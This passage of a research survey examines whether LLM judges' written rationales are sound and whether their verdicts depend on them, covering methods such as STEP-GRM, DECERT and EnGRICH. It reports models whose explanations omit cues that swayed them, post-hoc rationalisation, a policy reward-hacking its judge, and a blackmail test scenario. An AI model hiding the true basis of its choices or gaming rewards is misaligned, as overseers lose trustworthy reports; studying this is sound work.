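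*R-Align* accepts that this could happen in principle, but replies that strong models rarely fail the check, which it takes as a sign that good judges converge on the same reasons. GPT-5's low failure rates support this view. However, the lowest rates, 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and 1.6% on PPE, belong to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and graded the rationales. On HelpSteer3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B choose the preferred response about as often as Gemini does, but give the reference reasons much less often.

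A further problem is that many of the references are post-hoc justifications by design. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of several human annotators and was told to treat their findings as true. But RewardBench 2, PPE and most of the training data have no such comments, so the researchers gave Gemini the label and told it to explain why the labeled response was better. If it found no important difference, it had to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting.

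When Gemini judges the PPE pairs without seeing the label, it agrees with the human preference in only 62.7% of them. For more than a third of the pairs, then, the reference supports a response that Gemini would otherwise have rejected. Some of these references may be right, because the label can help Gemini notice a fault it had missed. Others probably justify an annotator's mistake or personal taste.

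The researchers checked Gemini's grading against that of human graders on 53 correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, and the two matched closely, with an F1 score of 0.90. But the human graders, like Gemini, compared each rationale with the reference. The test therefore shows that Gemini applies the reference as a person would, but leaves open whether there are good reasons the reference doesn't contain.

This objection weakens the absolute rates more than the comparisons between judges. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-14B were tested on the same pairs and against the same references, which on HelpSteer3 came from people. The rise from 40.0% to 46.9% therefore shows that outcome-only training moved the judge's reasons away from the annotators' reasons. It doesn't show how many of the new reasons were unsound and how many were good reasons that the annotators didn't mention. Telling them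 apart requires a grader that can accept a reason that isn't in the references.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, let the judge choose its own reasons and then check each one. Their method, STEP-GRM, has the judge write a list of criteria for the request. For a cooking question, one criterion might be that a response gives exact quantities. The judge marks each criterion as favoring A, favoring B or neutral, and then gives its overall verdict.

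A second model, which they call a probe, checks the marks. It reads the request, both responses and a single criterion, and decides which response that criterion favors. It doesn't see the other criteria or the judge's verdict, so it has no way to tell which response the judge is defending. The researchers trained the probe before the judge's reinforcement learning and then froze it, so that the two models could not adapt to each other. The judge's reward is

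reward = outcome + share of marks that match the probe + 0.2 × format

where the outcome and the format each score 1 or 0.

Suppose a judge correctly prefers response A and marks all four of its criteria in A's favor. The probe's marks match on two criteria, show a tie on the third and favor B on the fourth. The reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, compared with 2.2 for four matches. A judge with the wrong verdict but four matching marks gets 1.2, the same as a judge with the correct verdict and no matching marks. RM-NLHF gave no credit for good reasons when the verdict was wrong, because doing so had made its judge less accurate. STEP-GRM does give that credit and still improved accuracy.

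The probe accepts any criterion, including a trivial one, so a second training signal teaches the judge which criteria to raise. After the judge has written an evaluation, the program gives the same model a high-quality list of criteria and recalculates the probability of every token it wrote. Each token then gets the weight

weight = σ(5 · [log p(token | with list) − log p(token | without list)])

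A token's weight is 0.97 if the list doubles its probability, 0.5 if the list makes no difference, and 0.03 if the list halves it. Training reinforces tokens with high weights more strongly, so the judge learns to bring up the criteria that the list supports. After training, it doesn't need the list or the probe.

Chen and colleagues tested the judge's reasons on HelpSteer3, using human feedback that another model had organized into criteria. The table's middle column shows how well the judge's criteria match the human ones, and the last column shows how accurately the judge marked the criteria that matched.

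| Training | Verdicts correct | Match with human criteria | Marks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then outcome-only reinforcement learning | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| STEP-GRM without the list of criteria | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Outcome-only training again improved the verdicts while the reasons got worse. Of the two signals in STEP-GRM, the list mostly improved the choice of criteria, and the probe mostly improved the marks.

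Compared with outcome-only training, STEP-GRM raised the accuracy of the marks by more than eleven percentage points but the accuracy of the verdicts by less than two. If the judge based its verdicts on its marks, we would expect verdict accuracy to rise more. For a judge that marks five independent criteria, with no ties, and follows the majority, raising the accuracy of each mark from 54.3% to 65.8% would raise the accuracy of its verdicts from 58% to 78%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real criteria overlap, some matter more than others, and many corrections only change a mark to neutral without affecting the winner.

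Even so, the outcome-only judge reached 74.9%, although its marks would support only about 58% in this simple model. It probably judged the two responses as a whole and filled in the marks to match. The training curves fit this account, because without the probe's reward the judge's outcome reward kept rising while its agreement with the probe fell sharply. Grading the marks therefore seems to have corrected the marks on each criterion more than it corrected the overall judgment.

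The gains on other benchmarks were also small. With a 4B judge, STEP-GRM scored 85.3% on RewardBench and 74.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 83.5% and 73.2% for outcome-only training. Replacing the trained 4B probe with an untrained 32B model lowered both scores, so even a much larger model apparently needs some training to judge a single criterion in isolation.

### Auditing the argument itself

A STEM question in HelpSteer3 asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Response A correctly answers 6.62 hours. Response B makes a unit conversion error and answers about five minutes. Sun and colleagues sampled two judgments of this pair from Qwen3-8B, and both preferred A. One identified the conversion error, but the other called the five-minute answer factually correct and preferred A mostly for its presentation.

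The DECERT method scores a rationale in three ways without a reference explanation. One is soundness, which measures whether the rationale's claims are true and follow from one another. A program splits the rationale into claims and records which claims depend on which others. A verifier gives each claim two scores from 0 to 1, one for its evidence and one for its logic, and the program multiplies them. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.

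Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the issues that matter. GPT-4o mini lists up to six such issues from the request and the responses, without seeing the rationale or its verdict, and rates the importance of each. The coverage score is the importance-weighted share of these issues that the rationale addresses with sound claims.

Decision support measures whether the verified conclusions are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a fixed weight. For science and coding questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a judge chooses A, and its rationale establishes that A is better on correctness and instructions, finds a tie on clarity and omits completeness. DECERT assumes the worst about the missing criterion and counts it against the verdict:

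margin = 0.40 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.20 = 0.45

decision support = (1 + margin) / 2 = 0.725

If the same rationale ended in a verdict for B, its decision support would be only 0.075.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a rationale that fails badly in one respect can't make up for it in the others. In the example about light, the judgment that found the error scored 0.98 overall, and the other scored 0.49. The second judgment had perfect decision support, because its stated conclusions favored A, but its soundness was 0.23.

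Sun and colleagues used these scores to build training pairs for DPO. They collected eight judgments of each pair of responses, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When some verdicts were correct and some were wrong, they paired the best judgment with the worst, always ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. When all the verdicts were correct, DECERT paired the best-argued judgment with the worst-argued one if their scores differed by more than 0.25. Outcome-only training could not have used these cases, which supplied about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs.

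For comparison, the researchers trained outcome-only judges on data from the same source. They also tested the published 8B judge from *R-Align*. As before, JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is correct in both orders.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, outcome only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DECERT | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
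| Qwen3-8B, DECERT | 76.2% | 52.0% |
| *R-Align* 8B | 72.8% | 48.6% |

DECERT gained about three to four points with both models on both benchmarks, neither of which supplied its training data. The *R-Align* judge did no better than the outcome-only Qwen judge, although it trained on far more preference pairs. The two judges trained on different data, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of their rewards.

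The training pairs with only correct verdicts appear to account for much of DECERT's advantage. Adding them to outcome-only training raised the share of RM-Bench pairs that the Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. Some of this gain could come from having more training pairs. But the quality of the grading clearly mattered, because averaging the three scores instead of multiplying them lowered the result to 43.0%, worse than without these pairs. When the scores are averaged, a rationale with a fatal flaw can still score two thirds.

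DECERT also addresses the worry that graders merely teach a judge to copy its references. Its training used no human explanations, yet the judge's reasons moved closer to human ones. On Binghai Wang and colleagues' benchmark of separate human reasons, its average precision rose from 0.206 to 0.262. Without the pairs in which every verdict was correct, it reached only 0.221. The share of rationales with a conclusion that didn't follow also fell, from 21.5% to 3.3%.

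In another test, the researchers edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. The Llama judge's rationale updated its assessment of that issue in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and the Qwen judge's did so in 93.4%, up from 87.2%. The reasons therefore depend on what the responses contain, but the test doesn't measure whether the verdict depends on the reasons.

The graders also have weaknesses. Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 judgments in known ways and counted how often the overall score fell noticeably. It fell for 89.5% of rationales with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with a key issue removed. It also fell for about a fifth of rationales where the only change was the addition of true but irrelevant details.

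The list of important issues is the weakest part. People had listed the issues for 500 examples, and GPT-4o mini found only 29% of them. Only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. The list also works as a kind of reference, since a rationale loses coverage if it raises a good point that the list omits. But it avoids one fault of the *R-Align* references, because GPT-4o mini never sees the label.

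### Learning from people what to look for

Human critiques are one possible source of better lists. In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues used 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques to train a model that writes one to five key points about any two responses. A second model, the verifier, compares the judge's critique with each point. For example, if a key point is that response B's multiplication is wrong, a critique that only calls B less detailed misses the point, and one that says B multiplied correctly contradicts it.

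For m matched points, u missed points and e contradicted points, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and contradicts one has a q of 6/9, or 0.67. If it had missed the last point instead of contradicting it, q would be 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers q more than an omission does. The reward is 1 + 0.5q for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

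Another 48,000 training pairs have labels but no human critiques. On these, the model that writes the key points keeps learning from the labels. Its reward is higher when critiques with correct verdicts score higher against its list than critiques with wrong verdicts. When all eight of the judge's sampled verdicts on a pair are wrong, GRPO normally has nothing to reinforce. In that case, the judge revises one of its critiques after seeing the key points and the verifier's findings, but not the label. If the revised verdict is correct, the revision replaces the original judgment, and the judge learns from it as though it had written it without help.

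EnGRICH averaged 69.2% over seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B and 70.3% with Gemma 3 12B. Outcome-only training on the same 60,000 pairs averaged 65.9% and 67.4%. EnGRICH beat outcome-only training on every benchmark with both models, whereas the two earlier methods of grading reasons roughly matched it in the same experiment.

The researchers also removed parts of the method from the Gemma judge. The table identifies flawed critiques by the F1 threshold from RM-NLHF.

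| Gemma 3 12B judge | Average accuracy | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|---|
| EnGRICH | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| Without guided revisions | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| Without the reward for reasons | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Reasons supervised only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Key-point model frozen after learning from critiques | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Removing the reward for reasons lowered accuracy by about two points and did the most harm to the critiques. But the human critiques alone were not enough. When the key-point model stopped learning after its initial training on them, the judge was slightly less accurate than one trained only on outcomes. Supervising reasons only on the fifth of the pairs with human critiques was also no better than outcome-only training. The gain depended on applying the key points to new pairs and adjusting them until they separated correct verdicts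 from wrong ones, so labels helped determine what counted as a good reason.

The last row of the table also shows that better reasons don't guarantee better verdicts. With the key-point model frozen, the judge wrote fewer flawed critiques than it did without any reward for reasons, but its verdicts were less accurate.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the critiques were useful to another model. Each judge picked two of eight candidate answers to a problem and wrote a critique. A separate model then edited the answers, having been told to change only what the critique called for. Edits based on EnGRICH's critiques improved the answers more than edits based on the other judges' critiques. Part of the difference could be due to a better choice of answers to edit.

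### Policies trained with these judges

A policy may exploit a judge's poor reasons even when the judge does well on benchmarks. A judge that favors bulleted lists can choose correctly as long as the better responses happen to use them. But a policy trained with that judge can learn to add lists to everything.

*R-Align* used its judges to train a policy that started from Qwen3-8B. For each request, the judge compared the policy's response with a fixed response from another model. The policy earned +1 if its response won and −1 if its response lost or was far too long. The last column of the table gives the trained policy's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and general requests. Before training, the average was 53.9.

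| Judge used to train the policy | Judge's accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Judge's fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, *R-Align* | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, *R-Align* | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

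The two trained 8B judges provide the most useful comparison. Their accuracy differed by less than one point on all three judging benchmarks, but the *R-Align* judge's fidelity was four to eight points higher, and the policy trained with it scored 2.1 points higher. Unless the policy's gain is due to chance, something other than the accuracy of the judge's verdicts must explain it. The policy scored higher on Arena Hard v2 (59.5 instead of 53.1) but lower on a test of following precise instructions (26.9 instead of 30.3).

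The researchers also calculated how closely the policies' average scores tracked each measure of the judges. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for accuracy, and the other two benchmarks gave similar results. The correlations are based on only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B from *Reward Reasoning Model*. RRM-32B was about as accurate as the untrained Qwen3-14B, but 59.0% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts had failing rationales. The policy trained with RRM-32B earned steadily higher rewards while its benchmark scores collapsed.

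That single judge accounts for most of the difference between the two correlations. Across the six judges in the table, the correlation with the policy's score is about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. With so few judges, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.98, so these results can't establish that fidelity is the better predictor. RRM-32B gave good verdicts but poor reasons, and its policy was bad. But it also differs from the other judges in size and training, and any of these differences could have caused the collapse.

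The comparison of the six judges is confounded too. The larger judges tend to have higher fidelity and better policies. The two with the highest fidelity were also trained on explanations from Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, while the outcome-only judges were not. Their policies may have benefited from information in those explanations about what makes a good response, whether or not the judges' own reasons were sound.

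EnGRICH provides a second comparison with outcome-only training. Li and colleagues trained policies from Qwen3-4B with each of their Gemma judges.

| Judge used to train the policy | Following instructions (IFEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Creative writing (Arena Hard v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

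The policy trained with the outcome-only judge became slightly worse at following instructions, while the one trained with EnGRICH improved on all three tests. EnGRICH gave better reasons, but it was also almost three points more accurate than the other judge, so its verdicts alone could explain the better policy. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, also prepared the key points and labels that EnGRICH first learned from.

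Chen and colleagues used STEP-GRM to choose preference pairs for DPO. The policy trained with their 8B judge averaged 48.8 over two benchmarks, and the one trained with their 4B judge averaged 46.9, compared with 47.1 for Skywork-RM, a scalar reward model. They didn't train a policy with their outcome-only judge, so it isn't clear how much grading the reasons contributed.

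## Does the verdict depend on the reasons the model writes?

A judge could learn to write excellent reasons that don't affect its verdict. To test for this, researchers change the rationale, the verdict, the input or the network's internal state, and check what else changes. They have run such tests much more often on models that answer questions than on judges.

### Kinds of intervention

Most tests that edit a rationale go back to 2023. *CRoS* (Xiao Yu, Justin Chih-Yao Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three that Lanham and colleagues introduced that year. One cuts the rationale short and makes the model answer at once (early answering), another inserts errors into the steps (adding mistakes), and the third replaces the whole rationale with meaningless tokens of the same length (the filler test). If the answer stays the same under all three, it probably didn't depend on the rationale.

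Such edits can overstate how much the verdict depends on the reasons. Suppose a judge writes that response A gets a date wrong, that response B gets it right, and that B is therefore better. Changing the last sentence to "A is therefore better" would probably reverse the verdict, but only because that sentence already states the verdict. The point about the date might have had no influence. Xiao Yu and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem by inserting one sentence that revealed the answer into otherwise unchanged rationales. The early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on where they put the sentence.

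Edits can also understate how much a verdict depends on the reasons. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined scenarios in which a model may blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence of the model's reasoning with one written by hand or by another model hardly changed how often it did either. Replacements the model wrote itself had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they stopped the blackmail or whistleblowing altogether. The sentences from outside often looked out of place, and the model ignored them or quickly overwrote them. A clumsy edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the reasons.

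Another test is to pair each of the model's own rationales with the wrong item. *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction* (2026) did this with a model that writes a rationale and then predicts how active a stretch of DNA is. The correlation between predicted and measured activity fell from 0.82 to 0.02. A version that predicted directly from the same kind of prompt, without a rationale, reached 0.69. The model therefore followed the mismatched rationales even though the prompt contained enough information to do far better. This is clear evidence of dependence, but predicting DNA activity is a very different task from judging which reply a person would prefer.

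Researchers can also fix the verdict and have the model write a rationale for it. If the model readily justifies a verdict it would normally reject, a convincing rationale from it is poor evidence of how it reached its verdict. That doesn't show that it normally starts from the verdict. A related method cuts the reasoning short and forces an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) does this with DeepSeek-R1, allowing only one more token. If the forced answer matches the one the model gives after its full reasoning, the model may not have needed the rest of that reasoning, although the forced answer could also be a lucky guess.

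A third method adds an irrelevant cue to the input, such as a label describing a response's author. If the label changes the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale is incomplete, but the verdict may still depend on the rationale. For example, the label "written by an expert" might lead a judge to look for strengths in that response, write them down and base its verdict on them.

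The last method works on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes, those activations affect it, and repeating the swap at different layers or points in the text shows where the output becomes fixed. An alternative that takes less compute is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

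### Judges before and after they write

The most direct evidence on judges comes from comparing a judge's immediate verdict with the one it reaches after writing its reasons. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, did this with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters, on 620 pairs from JudgeBench and 419 from LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction. The prompt asked for a single character, but the three Qwen3 judges began to reason anyway on 12% to 49% of the JudgeBench pairs. For these pairs, the researchers also obtained a forced verdict by checking which of the two verdict tokens the model assigned the higher probability at the start.

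They then swapped the order of the responses. Among the 924 pairs on which a Qwen3 judge had not opened with a verdict, the verdict it was forced to give before reasoning changed in 89.7% of cases, almost always because the judge picked whichever response came first. After the judge had written its reasoning, the verdict changed in 47.5% of cases. The verdict therefore did depend on the written reasoning, since beforehand the judge had little except a preference for the first position. But random verdicts would also change about half the time, and both kinds of verdict were near chance on these pairs, so writing the reasoning removed a bias without leading the judge to the right answer.

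When a judge instead opened with a verdict and then kept writing, it rarely ended with a different one. In samples of 300 such pairs per judge, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 5.5% of the cases where the researchers could identify a final verdict, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama 3.1 8B in none. However, these judges had no special training in judging, and writing the verdict first may influence the reasoning that follows. These rates therefore don't measure how often a judge like J1, which learned to reason first, has decided before it starts reasoning.

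In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zheng Zhang, Lufei Li and colleagues (2026) varied whether judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. The judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each item on a list of criteria, and the researchers used these verdicts to train small policies with GRPO. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. These were all eight with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and four of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

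Zheng Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can make a weak judge's verdict worse. If so, the verdict depends on the critique. But a critique written after the verdict can't affect it, so policies trained on verdicts followed by a critique should have done about as well as those trained on verdicts alone. They did better, which must be due to the wording of the prompt or to chance. Either could also explain part of their lead over policies trained with judges that wrote the critique first.

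Two further comparisons had different results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when the prompt told them to give the verdict without an explanation. *CLEV* (2025), which had judges mark answers to factual questions as true or false, found no significant difference between giving the reasons first and giving the verdict first. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on the reasons, because two prompts can produce correct verdicts equally often but different verdicts on many items.

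None of these experiments edits the rationale of a judge trained to reason before its verdict. The closest evidence comes from Binghai Wang and colleagues, who rewarded a judge only for its reasons. Its verdicts came to contradict those reasons, so the outcome reward may normally help keep a judge's verdicts consistent with its reasons.

### Labels that move a judge's verdict

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added invented labels to pairs of responses without changing the responses themselves. They tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one condition, they labeled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the judges' choices and how often the judges' reasons mentioned the dates.

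| Judge | Factual answers: shift towards "2025" | Reasons that mention dates | Creative writing: shift towards "2025" | Reasons that mention dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

Someone who read only the reasons would miss most of the bias caused by the date labels. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted the most, by 71 points on creative writing, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers, where a recent date could reasonably matter, but almost never when judging creative writing, although the labels moved their choices nearly as much there.

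The judges had to give their choice before their reason, so these results show that explanations written afterwards leave out factors that influenced the choice. They are not evidence about whether a reason written before the choice affects it.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared judges that explain their verdict afterwards with judges that must collect evidence first. The researchers used 1,000 summaries and five open judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the two summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was better. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with labels saying that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software, with those labels swapped, or with impressive but meaningless badges.

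The judges worked in one of three ways. The baseline gave a verdict and then a brief explanation. A second version had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, although its printed prompt still lists the verdict before the explanation. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and ranked them by their scores.

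Tapwal and colleagues calculated what share of the change in verdicts went in the direction of the label. For the baseline, this share was 1.00 with all five judges under the first labeling, but about 0 once the labels were swapped. If the judges were following the labels, their verdicts should have shifted in the opposite direction after the swap. They may instead have favored one summary whenever any labels appeared. The share also doesn't measure how many verdicts changed, so it would be 1.00 even if only one verdict in a thousand changed, provided that change was in the direction of the label.

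A second result is easier to interpret. The researchers gave the judges swapped labels, asked for a verdict, and then revealed the correct labels. Baseline judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, and Proof-Before-Preference judges in 5% to 22%. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with repetition. This moved 4% to 11% of baseline judges' verdicts towards the longer summary, 9% to 14% of verdicts from judges that considered the four criteria, and at most 2% of verdicts from Proof-Before-Preference judges.

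So thinking about criteria made the judges more vulnerable to padding, while tying the verdict to recorded evidence seems to have protected them. But Proof-Before-Preference judges declared a tie on 82% to 94% of equal pairs when they saw no labels, whereas the baseline almost never did. A judge that calls nearly everything a tie has few verdicts that a cue could change. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so small differences between the five judges mean little.

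The explanations changed too, even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations with and without labels. These figures seem too high, because unrelated texts would score about 0.5 on their formula and two explanations of the same summaries should score well below that. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the researchers also define. Their scores for whether the wording supported the label are more plausible and varied widely, from about 0.43 for Mistral-7B to 0.10 or less for three of the other judges.

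### Where the verdict forms inside a judge

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examines the internals of 41 judges as they compare two answers. The judges did not write a rationale first. The researchers read each verdict from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, so the experiment shows how a judge decides in a single pass, but not what a rationale would add.

For each judge, the researchers ran 8 to 12 pairs of answers in both orders. They copied the activations at one depth of the network from one run into the other and recorded whether the verdict changed. In the median judge, copying first reversed most verdicts 58% of the way through the network. Translating the activations into words with the network's output layer revealed the verdict only at about 91%. The middle layers therefore determine the verdict before it is readable through the output layer. When judges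 scored a single answer against a list of criteria, the decision formed later, in the last tenth of the network.

A verdict formed this way can waste information. On the part of LLMBar where the worse answer looks better on the surface, 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Some of the probe's accuracy came from length, because the shorter answer usually won. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. In principle, a written rationale could help a judge use such information in its verdict, but Mukherjee and Sitaram say they don't know whether any judge uses it.

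Their appendix also lists a value of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which suggests that judges had usually reached a verdict before writing their reasons. The appendix doesn't explain how they measured this, so the number is weak evidence. A proper test would swap a judge's activations just before the rationale begins and check whether the final verdict matches the swapped activations or the written rationale.

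### A model that can fill in the verdict first

Fact checking lies between answering questions and judging responses, because the model must give a verdict on a claim and justify it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) studies this task with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. The model starts with a blank for every token of its output. At each step it fills in the token it is most confident about, wherever that is, and every token can depend on those before and after it. The model can therefore decide on either the verdict or the justification first, regardless of which comes first in the text.

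Devasier gave LLaDA 500 real-world claims, each with evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. LLaDA settled the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt placed the justification before it. Its accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict placed first and 89.0% with the justification placed first. When Devasier made the model write half of the justification before filling in the verdict, accuracy fell to 79.2%. With 90% written first, it fell to 71.9%. The results for the two classes imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so at that point LLaDA did no better than a model that always answered "refuted".

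Devasier next fixed the verdict at the wrong value and had LLaDA write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, mostly through bad logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). Finally, he gave these justifications back to the model with words such as "true" and "unsupported" hidden, and had it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by human annotators.

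LLaDA therefore depends on a justification when it has one. A model that ignored the justifications would have stayed near 86%, and one that always followed them would have scored about 44%, because that share of them argued for the right verdict. LLaDA's score fell about two thirds of the way from 86% to 44%. In normal use, though, LLaDA fixes the verdict before most of the justification is written, so the justification has little chance to influence the verdict.

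These results come from single runs of one model, which had room for only about 48 tokens of justification and already had the evidence in its prompt. Devasier tested two ordinary language models for comparison. One was slightly more accurate with the justification first and the other with the verdict first, but both differences were less than three points.

### Question answering and other decisions

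Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a cue in the prompt could change a model's answer while the model's reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same problem in models trained to reason at length, which seldom mentioned hints that had clearly changed their answers.

A later paper, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), studied when reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model wrote its answer, and in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision instead of arguing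 against it.

Results were different for puzzles. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained a probe to predict which of several candidates a model would finally name in artificial reasoning problems, such as chains of rules. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probe was right 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance (18.0%). The paper notes that this doesn't prove the model needs the rationale, since a probe can miss information and the absence of an early answer doesn't show where the later one comes from. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model can often tell from the request alone whether it needs a tool, while a chain of rules takes several steps to follow. This explanation would also fit the larger gains from reasoning on multi-step problems.

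Outcome-only training doesn't ensure that answers depend on the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) therefore proposed rewarding dependence directly, by measuring how much less probable the answer becomes when part of the rationale is missing. Xiao Yu and colleagues argue that this rewards the wrong thing, because cutting a rationale also removes information from it. Their own method, CRoS, keeps every step and changes only the order. Its score is

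F = log p₀(y | x, r) − average of log p₀(y | x, shuffled r)

where p₀ is the model before training and the average covers two shuffles. If a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after the original rationale and 0.4 and 0.2 after the two shuffled ones, F is about 1.04. If shuffling makes no difference, F is 0. Among the sampled rationales that reach the correct answer, training adds a bonus for those with the highest F and a penalty for those with the lowest.

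The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also planted hints in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor gave a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, another model checked whether the rationale acknowledged it.

| Gemma 3 4B | Accuracy on new puzzles | Acknowledges the hint | Sycophancy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
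| Untrained | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Outcome reward only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Outcome and early answering | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| Outcome and adding mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Outcome and CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

Outcome-only training had little effect on average on how often the model acknowledged hints. The average rate fell by 1.4 points, but the rate for hints hidden in metadata rose from 11.1% to 16.0%. CRoS raised the rate for all four kinds of hint and also produced the most accurate model.

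The 2023 tests worked poorly as rewards. When the early-answering test was the reward, rationales shrank from an average of 1,890 tokens to 350, and only 27% of them explicitly derived the answer. A model that writes little of use has to guess, so its answer changes easily when part of the text is removed, and the reward counts this as dependence. When the added-mistakes test was the reward, the share of rationales in which the model corrected itself fell from 18% to 12%. A model that catches errors is less affected by planted ones, so this reward discourages catching them.

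CRoS computes F with the untrained model, so it rewards rationales that would influence that model and doesn't measure how much the trained model relies on its own rationales. It would also work poorly for judges, because a judge that compares two responses on five independent points could base its verdict on all five and still reach the same verdict if the points were shuffled.

### Dependence without completeness or truth

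Even with CRoS, two thirds of the rationales didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. Xiao Yu and colleagues give an example in which a model trained with added mistakes wrote the correct mathematical expression, then gave a wrong result that matched the hint. The answer agrees with the last line of the rationale, so editing that line might well change the answer, but a reader would see only an arithmetic slip.

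*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests separately whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether the model reports that effect. The researchers insert a hint at the start of the model's reasoning, as though the model had written it. If the final answer then leaves out something it would otherwise have included, the inserted text caused the omission. They then ask the model to explain the change. As the title indicates, the reasoning influences the answer, but the models don't disclose this.

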